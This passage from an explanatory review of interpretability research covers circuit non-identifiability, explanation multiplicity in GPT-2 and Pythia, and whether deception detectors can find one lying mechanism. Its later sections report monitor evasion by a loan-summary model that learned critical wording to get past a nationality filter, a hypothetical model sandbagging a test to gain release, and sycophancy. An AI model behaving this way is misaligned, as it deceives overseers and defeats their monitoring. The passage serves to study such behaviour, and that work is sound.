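| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

If B were the whole mechanism, setting A to 1 would leave the output at 0 whenever X is 0, but in the real network the output becomes 1. The circuit {A} fails in the same way when we set B to 1. If X is 1 half the time and all five queries count equally, {A} and {B} each have an error of 0.2, and {A, B} has an error of 0. {A, B}, which the preference for small circuits had excluded, is now the single best answer.

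An auditor could also get a unique answer without more experiments by declaring that only {A} and the empty circuit are admissible. {A} is then the unique answer, but only because the auditor has assumed that B doesn't matter. If an auditor can test only ordinary inputs, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the whole tie, meaning that either pathway is enough and the data are consistent with both. If Y were a harmful behaviour, an auditor who reported only {A} and had the developer remove A would find the behaviour unchanged.

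### Four ways for an explanation to fail

Non-identifiability is one of four failures that Méloux and colleagues distinguish. The others are easy to mistake for it, but they have different remedies.

*Estimation error* comes from limited data, so more testing helps. An investigator can test only some of the possible sentences and interventions, and the circuit that does best on those may not be the best overall.

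*Misspecification* means that no admissible explanation is right. A researcher who searches only among circuits of attention heads will always report some set of heads, even if ordinary neurons perform much of the computation. More testing of the same circuits will not reveal the right explanation, because the search excluded it.

*Non-identifiability* means that at least two admissible explanations tie for the lowest error, no matter how much data the investigator collects on the chosen queries. A larger sample of ordinary inputs would never distinguish {A} from {B}.

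The remaining failure is a mismatch between the claim and the quantity measured. A researcher makes this mistake by citing a probe as proof that a network uses the information the probe detects. Similarly, the question of how much the output changes when we alter an attention head has a single answer, but that answer doesn't show that the mechanism is located in the head, since another pathway might do the same job.

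Interest-relativity is rightly missing from this list. A doctor who chooses to explain heart sounds has made no error, but she would make one, a mismatch, if she presented her explanation as an account of why the heart was pumping badly. An auditor makes the same error by searching for one narrow kind of lie and reporting that the model has no mechanism for deception.

### Redundancy and self-repair

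Explanations can tie for two different reasons. There may be too little evidence to choose between them, which Méloux and colleagues call underspecification. For example, many different probes can fit the same training examples but disagree about new ones. The behaviour may also be overdetermined, meaning that the network contains several pathways that would each be enough to produce it, as with A and B.

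Their example of overdetermination in a language model comes from *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind study of how a model with 7 billion parameters completes factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. The researchers disabled one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with outputs from other prompts. The model's support for its answer usually fell by less than the layer had directly contributed. A later attention layer contributed more than before, and some late layers that normally reduce support for the model's favoured answer reduced it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together made up for about 70% of the loss.

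McGrath and colleagues wondered whether the layer that produces the answer in the intact network is responsible for it, or the parts that compensate when that layer is removed. Some of this puzzle is just a choice of which question to ask. Someone explaining how the intact model answers can name the original layer, while someone who wants to stop the model from answering has to deal with the compensating parts too.

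Component B copies the input whether or not anyone changes A, but the later layers seemed to compensate only after the damage. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes redundancy from the Hydra effect for this reason.

More recent experiments suggest that much of the stepping in is an illusion. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, had four language models judge whether statements were true. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They then turned down the signal in those neurons by degrees, where earlier researchers had deleted components outright. A backup that switches on when the signal disappears should do nothing at first and then rise. What they found for 68 of the 81 later components they tested was a straight line:

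E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here E is how much the component supports the verdict, and λ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 normally, 0 when it is absent and −1 when it is reversed. "Own" is the part of the component's contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is a fixed number for each component. In 52 of the 68, γ was negative. These components typically push against the verdict when the model is intact and push less as the signal weakens, so what looked like repair was more like a reduction in opposition.

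Ahmad and colleagues studied different models and a different task from McGrath and colleagues, so they have not shown that every case of self-repair works this way. But they found the same pattern on the name task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed a straight line, and all seven acted as brakes. Varying the signal gave several points on the line, which ruled out a backup in these cases, whereas deleting a component gives only one point, which is not enough to tell a brake from a backup.

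### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can list all the explanations of a language model, so it is hard to know how many would tie. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough that they could list every explanation. They trained the networks to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They did not count explanations as incompatible for differences of interest alone, because they accept that explanations can coexist when their goals or ways of simplifying differ. They called two explanations incompatible only if both had the same goal and the same way of simplifying, but described different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

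One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such readings each, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that might carry out each step. To test a match, they ran the network on one input, copied the chosen neurons' activations into a run on another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 ways of placing an algorithm in the network that passed this test perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

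In another of their networks, one neuron could be read in two ways. Its activation was highest when both inputs were 0, lower when one was 1, and lowest when both were 1. Reading it as a logic gate requires a cutoff between "on" and "off". With a low cutoff, the neuron is on unless both inputs are 1, and with a high cutoff, it is on only when both are 0. These are different gates, and they belong to different algorithms for XOR. One circuit in this network had 24 valid readings, half using the low cutoff and half the high one.

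It is debatable whether these two readings conflict. The neuron distinguishes three cases, and each reading leaves out one of the distinctions. Someone who allowed a neuron to have three values could accept both as partial descriptions. Some of the 45,543 readings may therefore result from the investigator's choice to admit only on–off gates. This argument doesn't work when two explanations place the same step in different neurons.

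For this second network, reading circuits as logic gates produced 114,230 explanations. When the researchers started from algorithms instead, they tried all 56 formulas for XOR that the network was deep enough to compute, and only four fitted, in 12 placements altogether. Although the totals do not count quite the same things, the second method, which relied on interventions, left far fewer explanations, but still more than one.

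Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The true numbers of readings are higher, because the researchers had to skip the larger circuits. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. This is somewhat reassuring for language models, which do many tasks with the same components, but they are also vastly larger than these networks.

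They could not list all the circuits of anything much bigger. In a network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, they searched only the last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Whether language models have the same problem is partly a separate question. But in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 chosen neurons and often found two that shared no neurons and could each change a model's answer.

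### What richer questions can fix

Adding queries can reduce non-identifiability. Suppose at least one admissible explanation answers every query correctly. An explanation that answers a list of queries correctly also answers any part of that list correctly, so adding a query can only remove explanations from the tie or leave it unchanged, and removing queries cannot break a tie.

In the two-pathway network, we knew which queries to add. In a large network, some pathways may work only in certain contexts, and Méloux and colleagues say finding the interventions that separate the pathways is an open problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists assumptions behind experiments that swap activations, including that the swap does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. An auditor who hasn't found the right intervention must make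 such an assumption without being able to check it.

The guarantee also does not hold when no admissible explanation is perfect, as is usually the case in language models. Even the 26-head circuit did not match the whole model exactly. If every candidate gets something wrong, a different candidate may be better for new queries even though the first is still as good an answer to the original queries.

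Some competing explanations might fit the results of every possible query equally well. Physicists can describe a planet's motion with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which seem to posit different underlying things but make identical predictions. An auditor need not worry much about such cases. If two explanations agree about what the model will do on every input and after every intervention, a decision about its behaviour doesn't depend on which one is true.

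Interest-relativity does not shrink in the same way, because somebody has to choose the richer list of queries and decide how much each one counts. Including every query would not avoid the choice, because the only explanation certain to answer all of them is a complete copy of the network, and people can follow only a handful of interacting parts. A useful explanation has to leave things out, and what it can safely leave out depends on what someone wants it for. If we added the doctor's questions about heart sounds to the surgeon's questions about pumping, the best explanation might well include the chest wall, which the surgeon would still have no use for.

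## Do two auditors with the same question report the same circuit?

Researchers counted every explanation of the tiny XOR networks, but they cannot do that for a language model. They can instead analyse one behaviour of one model many times, using different settings that a competent analyst might choose, and see how often the answer changes.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, did this with a legal use in mind. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation covering "the general logic of the AI system". It also gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions about them. A provider could well file a circuit as evidence of how its system works, though the passages Mahale quotes don't mention circuits. Mahale argues that this evidence has value only if another analyst using the same tool on the same system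 would reach a compatible account.

### Thousands of analyses of one task

Mahale used GPT-2 small and the name task. The model's components have 32,491 connections between them, and a circuit here is a subset of those connections. To find one, an analyst has to choose:

- how to estimate the importance of each connection;
- what to put in place of a connection's signal when removing it, such as zero or an average;
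- which altered sentences to take replacement signals from;
- how to score the resulting circuit;
- how good a score is good enough;
- how to word the prompts;
- which random sample of prompts to use.

Mahale took every option from published software and fixed the plan before running the main experiment. One method of estimating importance crashed every time on the software's own standard task. The remaining options gave 15,840 combinations, called specifications. In 8,279 of them, no circuit scored well enough by the specification's own rule. The other 7,561 each produced a claim.

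A provider would file a statement in words, so Mahale wrote a program that turned each circuit into such a statement. The program classified the circuit as lying mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and its components as few, moderate in number or widely distributed, which allowed nine different statements. The flip rate is the share of specification pairs that lead to different statements.

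Suppose ten analysts study a model. Five report that the circuit is in the early layers, three say late and two say middle. There are 45 pairs of analysts. Ten pairs agree on "early", three on "late" and one on "middle", so 31 pairs disagree and the flip rate is 31/45, or 69%. In general,

F = 1 − [sum of n(n − 1) over all statements] / [N(N − 1)],

where N is the number of analysts and n is the number who made a given statement.

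Mahale also proposes a rule for when a claim is fit to file, or "filable". At a tolerance of α, the most common statement must account for at least 1 − α of the specifications. In the example, that share is 50%, so the claim fails even at a tolerance of 20%. If nine of the ten analysts had said "early", the share would be 90% and the claim would pass at a tolerance of 10%.

For GPT-2 small, the flip rate was 73.2%, and the highest possible rate with nine statements is about 89%. The most common statement accounted for 41.1%, short of the 80% that Mahale's loosest tolerance requires. It placed the behaviour in the early layers, in a widely distributed circuit. The second most common, at 28.5%, placed it in the late layers, in a few components. Even a much cruder statement, with only two possible versions, differed in 39.5% of pairs. The circuits themselves also overlapped little. The median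 pair shared 4% of the connections that appeared in either circuit, compared with about 0.3% for two random circuits of typical size.

### Would common standards fix it?

A regulator might respond by requiring all auditors to use the same settings. Fixing the rule for scoring a circuit had the largest effect, lowering the flip rate to 59.4%. Fixing any other single setting lowered it by about three percentage points at most. A regulator could also easily standardise the wrong setting. The choice of replacement signals explained most of the variation in circuit size, but fixing the method of removal hardly changed how often the statements differed.

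Choosing a scoring rule partly means choosing which question to ask. One rule, sufficiency, scores a circuit on how well it does the task alone, while another, comprehensiveness, scores it on how much removing it impairs the task. Someone who wants to explain a behaviour could reasonably choose a different rule from someone who wants to disable it. Some of the disagreement is therefore interest-relative, but most of it remained when every analyst used the same rule.

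A regulator could go further and fix all seven settings. Analysts would then agree because they had run the same program on the same data, so their agreement would not be evidence that the program had found the right circuit. Mahale's filability rule has a similar limit, because a statement can be wrong even if 95% of specifications support it. The provider also declares which settings are defensible, and could leave out those that give unwelcome results.

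Circuit size mattered more than any of the settings. Among circuits with the same number of connections, the flip rate was 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of the same size, so the search results reflected something about the model. A random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component in the model, so it always leads to the same statement. This made random circuits look more consistent than real ones when Mahale pooled all sizes.

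The 73.2% also depends on which circuits we count. About a third of the claims came from circuits with ten connections, which got about 51% of the sentences right, little better than guessing between the two names. Many auditors would discard them. Another third or so came from circuits with at least 5,000 connections. Circuits of the same size in this group agreed perfectly, but so did random circuits of those sizes. Dropping both groups would still leave disagreement, because the flip rate was between 34% and 58% at every size in between.

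### What does it mean to remove the rest of the network?

The scoring rule matters so much because a faithfulness score depends on the experiment as well as the circuit. To see what a circuit does alone, we have to remove the rest of the model, and there are several ways to do that. Mahale builds on 2024 work by Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders, who found that seemingly insignificant changes in the removal method could greatly change the score.

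*CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents tools for finding and testing circuits, reports scores for twelve circuits from several families of language model. All twelve scored at least 0.91 on a test that swaps activations between inputs. On a test that sets everything outside the circuit to zero, their scores ranged from 0.24, for the name task in Google's Gemma-2-2B, to 1.00, for the same task in Phi-2.

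Researchers can also disagree about how much of the network lies outside the circuit. Suppose a circuit includes one connection, from head A to head B. A strict test keeps only that connection, while a lenient test keeps all of A's outgoing connections, including those the search never selected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the same set of connections was 22 to 85 percentage points more accurate under the lenient test than under the strict one, with the biggest difference in the largest model.

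A circuit can get a terrible faithfulness score just because the score is a ratio. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) define faithfulness as the circuit's effect divided by the full model's effect, so a perfect score is 1. If the full model's effect on a sentence is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.11, the score is 11, even though the two effects differ by only 0.10. They found that the most extreme scores on single sentences usually came from dividing by a number close to zero. An auditor who reports "87% faithful" should therefore say what they did to the rest of the network and how they averaged the score.

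### Different circuits for the same computation

Perhaps the thousands of different circuits from Mahale's specifications all describe one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by Bayat Makou and colleagues, argues that this happens in at least some models. The paper studies five models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In its word-copying task, the model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and has to produce the target.

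The rule is the same for common and rare words, so they could vary word frequency without changing the task. They divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. For each condition they searched for a circuit three times, with new words each time. Their search method goes through the connections one at a time and drops any whose removal barely changes the output. Across five models, this gave 75 circuits.

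The circuits looked different. We can measure overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Average overlap between circuits from the same band fell from 0.80 in the smallest model to 0.39 in the largest, and overlap between circuits from different bands was 0.01 to 0.03 lower. An auditor who found one circuit for common words and another for rare words might well report two copying mechanisms.

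But the differences had little effect on what the circuits could do. A circuit worked about as well on a new sample of words from its own band as on the sample used to find it. When the researchers added the connections found for only one band to those shared by all five conditions, the additions helped 81% to 97% as much on other bands as on their own band. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement, with another 75 circuits, gave similar results.

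Tests that could never detect a difference would have given the same results, so the researchers built a case with a known difference. They trained ten small networks on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue, the network had to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. In six networks, the researchers used interventions to confirm that copying depended on attention heads and memorised answers depended on blocks of ordinary neurons. They then ran their usual search and tests on these six. Pairs of circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for pairs for different rules. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

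This control shows that the tests can detect a real difference, but this difference was easy to detect because the two rules require different answers, so a circuit for one doesn't work for the other. Two mechanisms that reached the same answer in different ways could still pass every transfer test. The shared core is stronger evidence for a single copying mechanism. Earlier research had identified an attention pattern that models use for copying, and in the largest model all 25 heads with that pattern were part of the connections common to every condition.

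### Why the two studies disagree about function

Mahale considered whether the GPT-2 circuits might be interchangeable and concluded that they were not. Two circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, in the sense that both got the sentence right or both got it wrong. But two circuits with the same accuracy will often agree by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

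A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015.

Bayat Makou and colleagues emphasise raw agreement, which was between 78% and 93% in their four larger models. But they also calculated kappa, which was near zero for circuits from the same band and somewhat higher, between 0.15 and 0.27, for circuits from different bands. Measured by kappa, the two studies' results differ little.

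Suppose two circuits each get 95% of sentences right and make their mistakes independently. Both will be right on 90.25% of sentences and both wrong on 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%, and kappa is zero. We can't tell from either number whether the circuits share a mechanism. Two unrelated mechanisms would also agree 90.5% of the time if they were equally accurate, and two incomplete copies of the same mechanism could make different mistakes because they were missing different connections.

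The circuits also differed in quality. Mahale's smallest circuits performed so close to chance that they contained hardly any mechanism to compare. The copying circuits had hundreds or thousands of connections, and each one in the four larger models recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.

The search method probably contributed to this. Mahale's methods estimate the importance of each connection separately and keep the highest-ranked ones, which may not connect into a working circuit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a method of this kind on the copying task, its circuits recovered 2–15% of the four larger models' accuracy, while circuits of the same size from their usual method recovered 79–99%.

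The tasks may matter too, since copying seems to rely on one well-understood mechanism, whereas the name task involves backup heads and may use different circuits for different sentence patterns. And Mahale varied the analyst's settings, while Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly varied the words. It would help to rerun Mahale's specifications, keep only the circuits that perform well, and apply the transfer tests to those. Mahale planned a repeat on one of the Pythia models but had not run it by August 2026.

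For now, given Mahale's results, auditors shouldn't rely on a report that a behaviour is "in the late layers" if it comes from one run with one set of settings. They also shouldn't infer two mechanisms just because two circuits look different, as the results of Bayat Makou and colleagues show. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend searching at least three times and keeping the connections that appear in most of the runs. This takes a lot of computing. Their 75 copying circuits took about 736 hours on specialised chips, for models that are tiny by current standards.

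### Looking for a second circuit on purpose

If a developer removes a circuit for a harmful behaviour, an auditor will want to know whether another circuit can produce the same behaviour. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small, then looked for alternatives by searching again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each ranked the right name higher on every test sentence, with everything outside the circuit set to zero. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both. Their components overlapped by 64%, so the circuits largely connected the same components in different ways. On eight other tests, pairs of accurate circuits shared between 5% and 11% of their connections. When the researchers found 20 circuits for the name task,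 with an average accuracy of 99.6%, only 11 connections appeared in all 20.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are present and active when the model runs normally, but their own results leave room for doubt. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing would give. This happened even though the second circuit could do the task alone and all but 96 of its connections were still in the model. Perhaps the second circuit needed the missing connections, or other parts of the network interfered with it. A developer might find this result encouraging, although the search was designed to favour circuits whose removal does damage.

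The researchers also found a circuit of three connections, running from the input through one block of neurons and one attention head to the output. On its own, this circuit got 86.7% of the sentences right. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This is puzzling, because the connections form a chain and cutting one link should break it.

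When the researchers banned all three connections, they could not find an accurate circuit for the name task as a whole. They then split the task by the order of the two names and found accurate circuits for each order that used none of the three. So whether those connections are indispensable depends on whether an auditor counts the two orders as one phenomenon or two.

The circuits were also more alike when the question was more demanding. With a method called Edge Pruning, the lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6% when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

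### A proof that alternatives exist

Chen and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem. It says that, under certain conditions, a model contains two accurate circuits with little overlap. The main argument is about counting:

1. Assume that each connection adds a fixed amount to each of the D test results, where a result might be the model's score for one name in one sentence. A circuit's effect is then the sum of the effects of its connections.
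2. Consider circuits with s connections, each of which changes any result by at most B. Divide the range of possible results into steps of size δ. There are then at most K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D distinguishable combinations of results, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
3. If there are more circuits than combinations, at least two circuits must have the same combination. Their effects on every result then differ by at most δ.
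4. If there are enough more circuits than combinations, some pair with the same combination must also have little overlap.
5. Suppose the model prefers its chosen answer by more than twice the error that a circuit introduces. The circuit then gives the same answer as the model.

The theorem leaves out the normalisation steps in real language models, which rescale activations and so prevent effects from simply adding up. It also assumes that the two circuits behave like the full model. The counting shows only that they behave like each other, so without this assumption both could be equally bad at the task.

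The theorem's guarantee also depends on the number of test results. In its simplified picture, GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 13 connections each, so its 156 connections allow at most 2^156 circuits. K is at least 2^D, so with 156 or more test results there are at least as many combinations as circuits, and the argument no longer guarantees a match. Alternative circuits may still exist, as the experiments suggest, but the theorem gives little reason to expect them under extensive testing.

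### Repeating the search and rewording the prompt

An auditor who keeps the same settings and draws a new random sample often gets a similar circuit. In *CircuitKIT*, the components of repeated circuits overlapped by 0.80 to 0.92 on average. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for the circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things, reports an overlap of at least 0.8 across three runs. For image models, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found more consistent circuits with larger datasets, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) kept overlap above 0.95 with a method designed to guarantee stability. These results fit Mahale's, where fixing the random sample lowered the flip rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Together they show that auditors can repeat their own work, which is easier than agreeing with someone who made different choices.

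Rewording the prompt is harder to deal with. Wu and colleagues found circuits for individual sentences in which GPT-2 small had to match a verb to its subject. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. People can phrase a task in endless ways, so the researchers doubt anyone can find a complete circuit for it. In one case, they used a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs in another, but the model moved towards singular verbs instead.

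They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. The model's circuits would then determine where one phenomenon ends and another begins. This might help someone predict the effect of an intervention, but it would not suit an auditor looking for lies, who cares about all of them, however many circuits produce them. Low overlap between templates also doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, as the copying experiments showed.

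Some interventions may not require a stable circuit. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to construct a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In Gemma-2-2B, drawing new examples changed the circuit for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and the two versions had an overlap of only 0.58. But the steering vectors had a similarity of 0.97 out of 1 and reduced sycophancy by nearly the same amount. A developer could have some confidence in that intervention without knowing exactly which connections belong to the circuit, although two draws is a small test.

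The language models in these experiments have at most a few billion parameters, and most of the tasks have a one-word answer. Mahale's 73.2% comes from a single task in GPT-2 small, and Mahale says it is not obvious whether the figure would rise or fall in a larger model. From the smallest Pythia model to the largest, the overlap between circuits roughly halved, while the connections found for one band became more useful on the others. If both trends continued, auditors of a large model would report very different circuits, but the differences would matter less. Five small models from one family are too few to show whether the trends would continue.

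## Is there one deception mechanism to find?

Researchers found very different circuits for the name task, even though it has a right answer that anyone can check. Deception is harder to study because people disagree about which behaviour counts. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Without such examples, nobody can tell how well a detector works.

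Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind want to detect strategic deception, which means trying to give someone a false belief to bring about an outcome. For example, a model would be deceiving strategically if it deliberately did badly on a test because it expected a poor score to get it released.

### Stick insects, opossums and poker players

They adapt a scheme from research on animals, with three levels of deception. A stick insect deceives passively, because its body looks like a twig whatever it does. An opossum that plays dead responds to a threat by instinct, without needing any idea of what the predator will think. This is conditioned deception, which an animal can also learn. A poker player who bluffs deceives strategically, because she wants her opponent to believe she has a strong hand and fold.

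A single act seldom shows which level of deception is involved. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needs to go out, and then plays in the garden. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, conditioning is the better explanation. Researchers can test a language model in a similar way, by changing the prompt and seeing whether the model's behaviour depends on what its audience is likely to believe.

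One of their examples is a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of writing critically about some people. Smith and colleagues guess it was a habit, but they think it would take further investigation to know.

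An auditor who counts conditioned deception as deception would look for whatever makes these summaries more critical, while one who counts only strategic deception would look for a mechanism that depends on what the monitor will conclude, and might correctly report that the model has none. The two could disagree about whether the model has a "deception mechanism" while agreeing on all the facts.

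Which choice is better can depend on the audit's purpose. A bank worried about discrimination needs the broader search. Smith and colleagues exclude behaviour such as flattery from their target because developers can measure it by watching the model and then train it away. They focus on strategic deception because a model might hide it from such measurements if it detects that it is being tested.

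### Is the model lying, acting or mistaken?

Models seldom deceive without encouragement, so researchers often put them in fictional scenarios. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used test of honesty, the model plays an agent guarding secret documents under the White House. After a breach, the President asks whether the documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were and described itself snapping to attention. MASK would count this as dishonest, but an actor who speaks false lines on stage isn't lying to the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real products.

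A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and they found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. If Gemini had come to believe the claim, it was making an honest mistake. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

They say that a model has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. But several beliefs may predict the behaviour equally well. Someone who says he left his keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is in the bedroom or in a coat pocket. Models are harder to interpret than people, partly because we also don't know what goals to attribute to them. So even after an auditor has settled on a definition of deception, the model's behaviour may not determine which replies meet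 it.

Many researchers now look instead for knowing falsehoods, which are statements a model makes while believing them to be false. They then don't have to establish an intention to mislead, but they still have to know what the model believes. Training a model to hold a belief and deny it may not ensure that it holds the belief. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, reviewed seven families of models that others had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One of them was meant to know that the user was a woman and keep this secret, but on new tasks it assumed 23% of the time that the user was a man.

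### What would the lies have in common?

Even with perfect labels, a detector could recognise new cases only if they had something in common with the old ones. Smith and colleagues describe four possibilities.

A model might have to write out its plan to deceive before carrying it out. The common element would then be in the model's written reasoning, and nobody would need to look at its activations. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought that existing models mostly did have to write out their plans for complex deception.

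Interpretability tools could detect deception most easily if some feature had to be active whenever the model deceives, whether that feature helps cause the deception or is a side effect of it. A lie detector could also use a feature that distinguishes true statements from false ones, whoever makes them.

At the other extreme is a hypothetical model that is just an enormous table of questions and stored answers. Some of the answers might be deceptive, but nothing inside the table would distinguish them from the rest. Smith and colleagues do not think such a table could exist in practice. Storing every possible output of GPT-3 would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

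Their more realistic hard case is a chess program that chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. It may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for the piece behind it. An opponent can learn to expect this, even though the program has no component for discovered attacks. The mechanism that produces them is the search itself, which also produces every other move. If a language model deceived people in this way, an auditor could draw a correct boundary around the mechanism and still be unable to tell deception from anything else the model does.

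### Training a probe on pairs of instructions

Most of the evidence on what lies have in common comes from probes. A popular way to train one is to give a model the same statement under an honest and a deceptive instruction. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, do this as follows:

1. Take a short factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
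2. Insert it as the model's reply after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person. Then insert the same reply after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person.
3. Record the activations at each token of the reply, where a token is a word or part of a word. Leave out the last five, so that the probe can't use the truth or falsity of the finished statement.
4. Train a classifier to tell from the activations which instruction came first.

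The researchers supply the model's words here, so the model does not choose to deceive anyone. The probe learns how an instruction to be deceptive changes the activations. Researchers hope the activations will change in a similar way when a model decides to deceive someone.

A 2025 paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues made the method popular. It reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of deceptive replies caught to 73.2%.

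Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the set of factual statements, the tokens and the layer. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in probe performance, while each of the other factors explained less than 3%. On a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of what the model says. The 70.6% shows only that a probe's performance depends heavily on the contrast it was trained on, which would also be true if the probes were responding to something else that the instructions changed, such as tone. The share of variance also depends on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they tried only three layers. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) found that changing the layer took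 a probe from nearly always wrong to nearly always right on one kind of lie in Llama 3.3 70B.

### One probe or sixteen?

Natarajan and colleagues then wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, including white lies, bluffs, forgery and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive reply above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

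The standard honest–deceptive pair had a mean AUC of 0.689, with scores ranging from 0.374 to 0.984. The mean suggests that the datasets share something the probe can detect. But at the lowest score, the probe did worse than guessing, tending to rate honest replies as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

The best single probe had a mean AUC of 0.721, so none of the instruction pairs tested gave a good universal detector. A better one might still exist, especially since this probe was chosen using 150 replies from only three of the datasets.

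When they picked the best of the deception-type probes separately for each dataset, the mean rose to 0.797. They chose after seeing the results, so some of the improvement could be luck. To check, they split each dataset in half, picked the best probe on one half and tested it on the other. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the differences between probes were largely real.

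It is less clear that a probe does best because it matches the type of deception. On new test data written for each of the 16 types, the matching probe came in the top three for eight types, when about three would by chance. For evasion, hoaxes and forgery, many of the other probes also did well, and Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may partly detect a signal common to all deception. The probes' scores also fell into groups, with those for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and three other types agreeing closely, so the model does not seem to have a separate signal for each of the 16 types.

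They also trained probes directly on part of each dataset and tested them on the rest. These probes reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive replies within almost any of them. But that information may not be about deception. If the deceptive replies in a dataset tend to come from certain scenarios, for example, a probe can succeed by detecting the scenarios. For the same reason, the gap between 0.721 and 0.993 doesn't show that there are ten mechanisms. Each probe may have relied on whichever cue was easiest to learn from its own dataset, even if all ten datasets also contained a common signal.

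Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception worry them and to build probes for those. This is sensible whether or not the kinds have separate mechanisms, but an organisation that follows the advice has to choose the phenomenon before it builds the probes.

### Lies that nobody asked for

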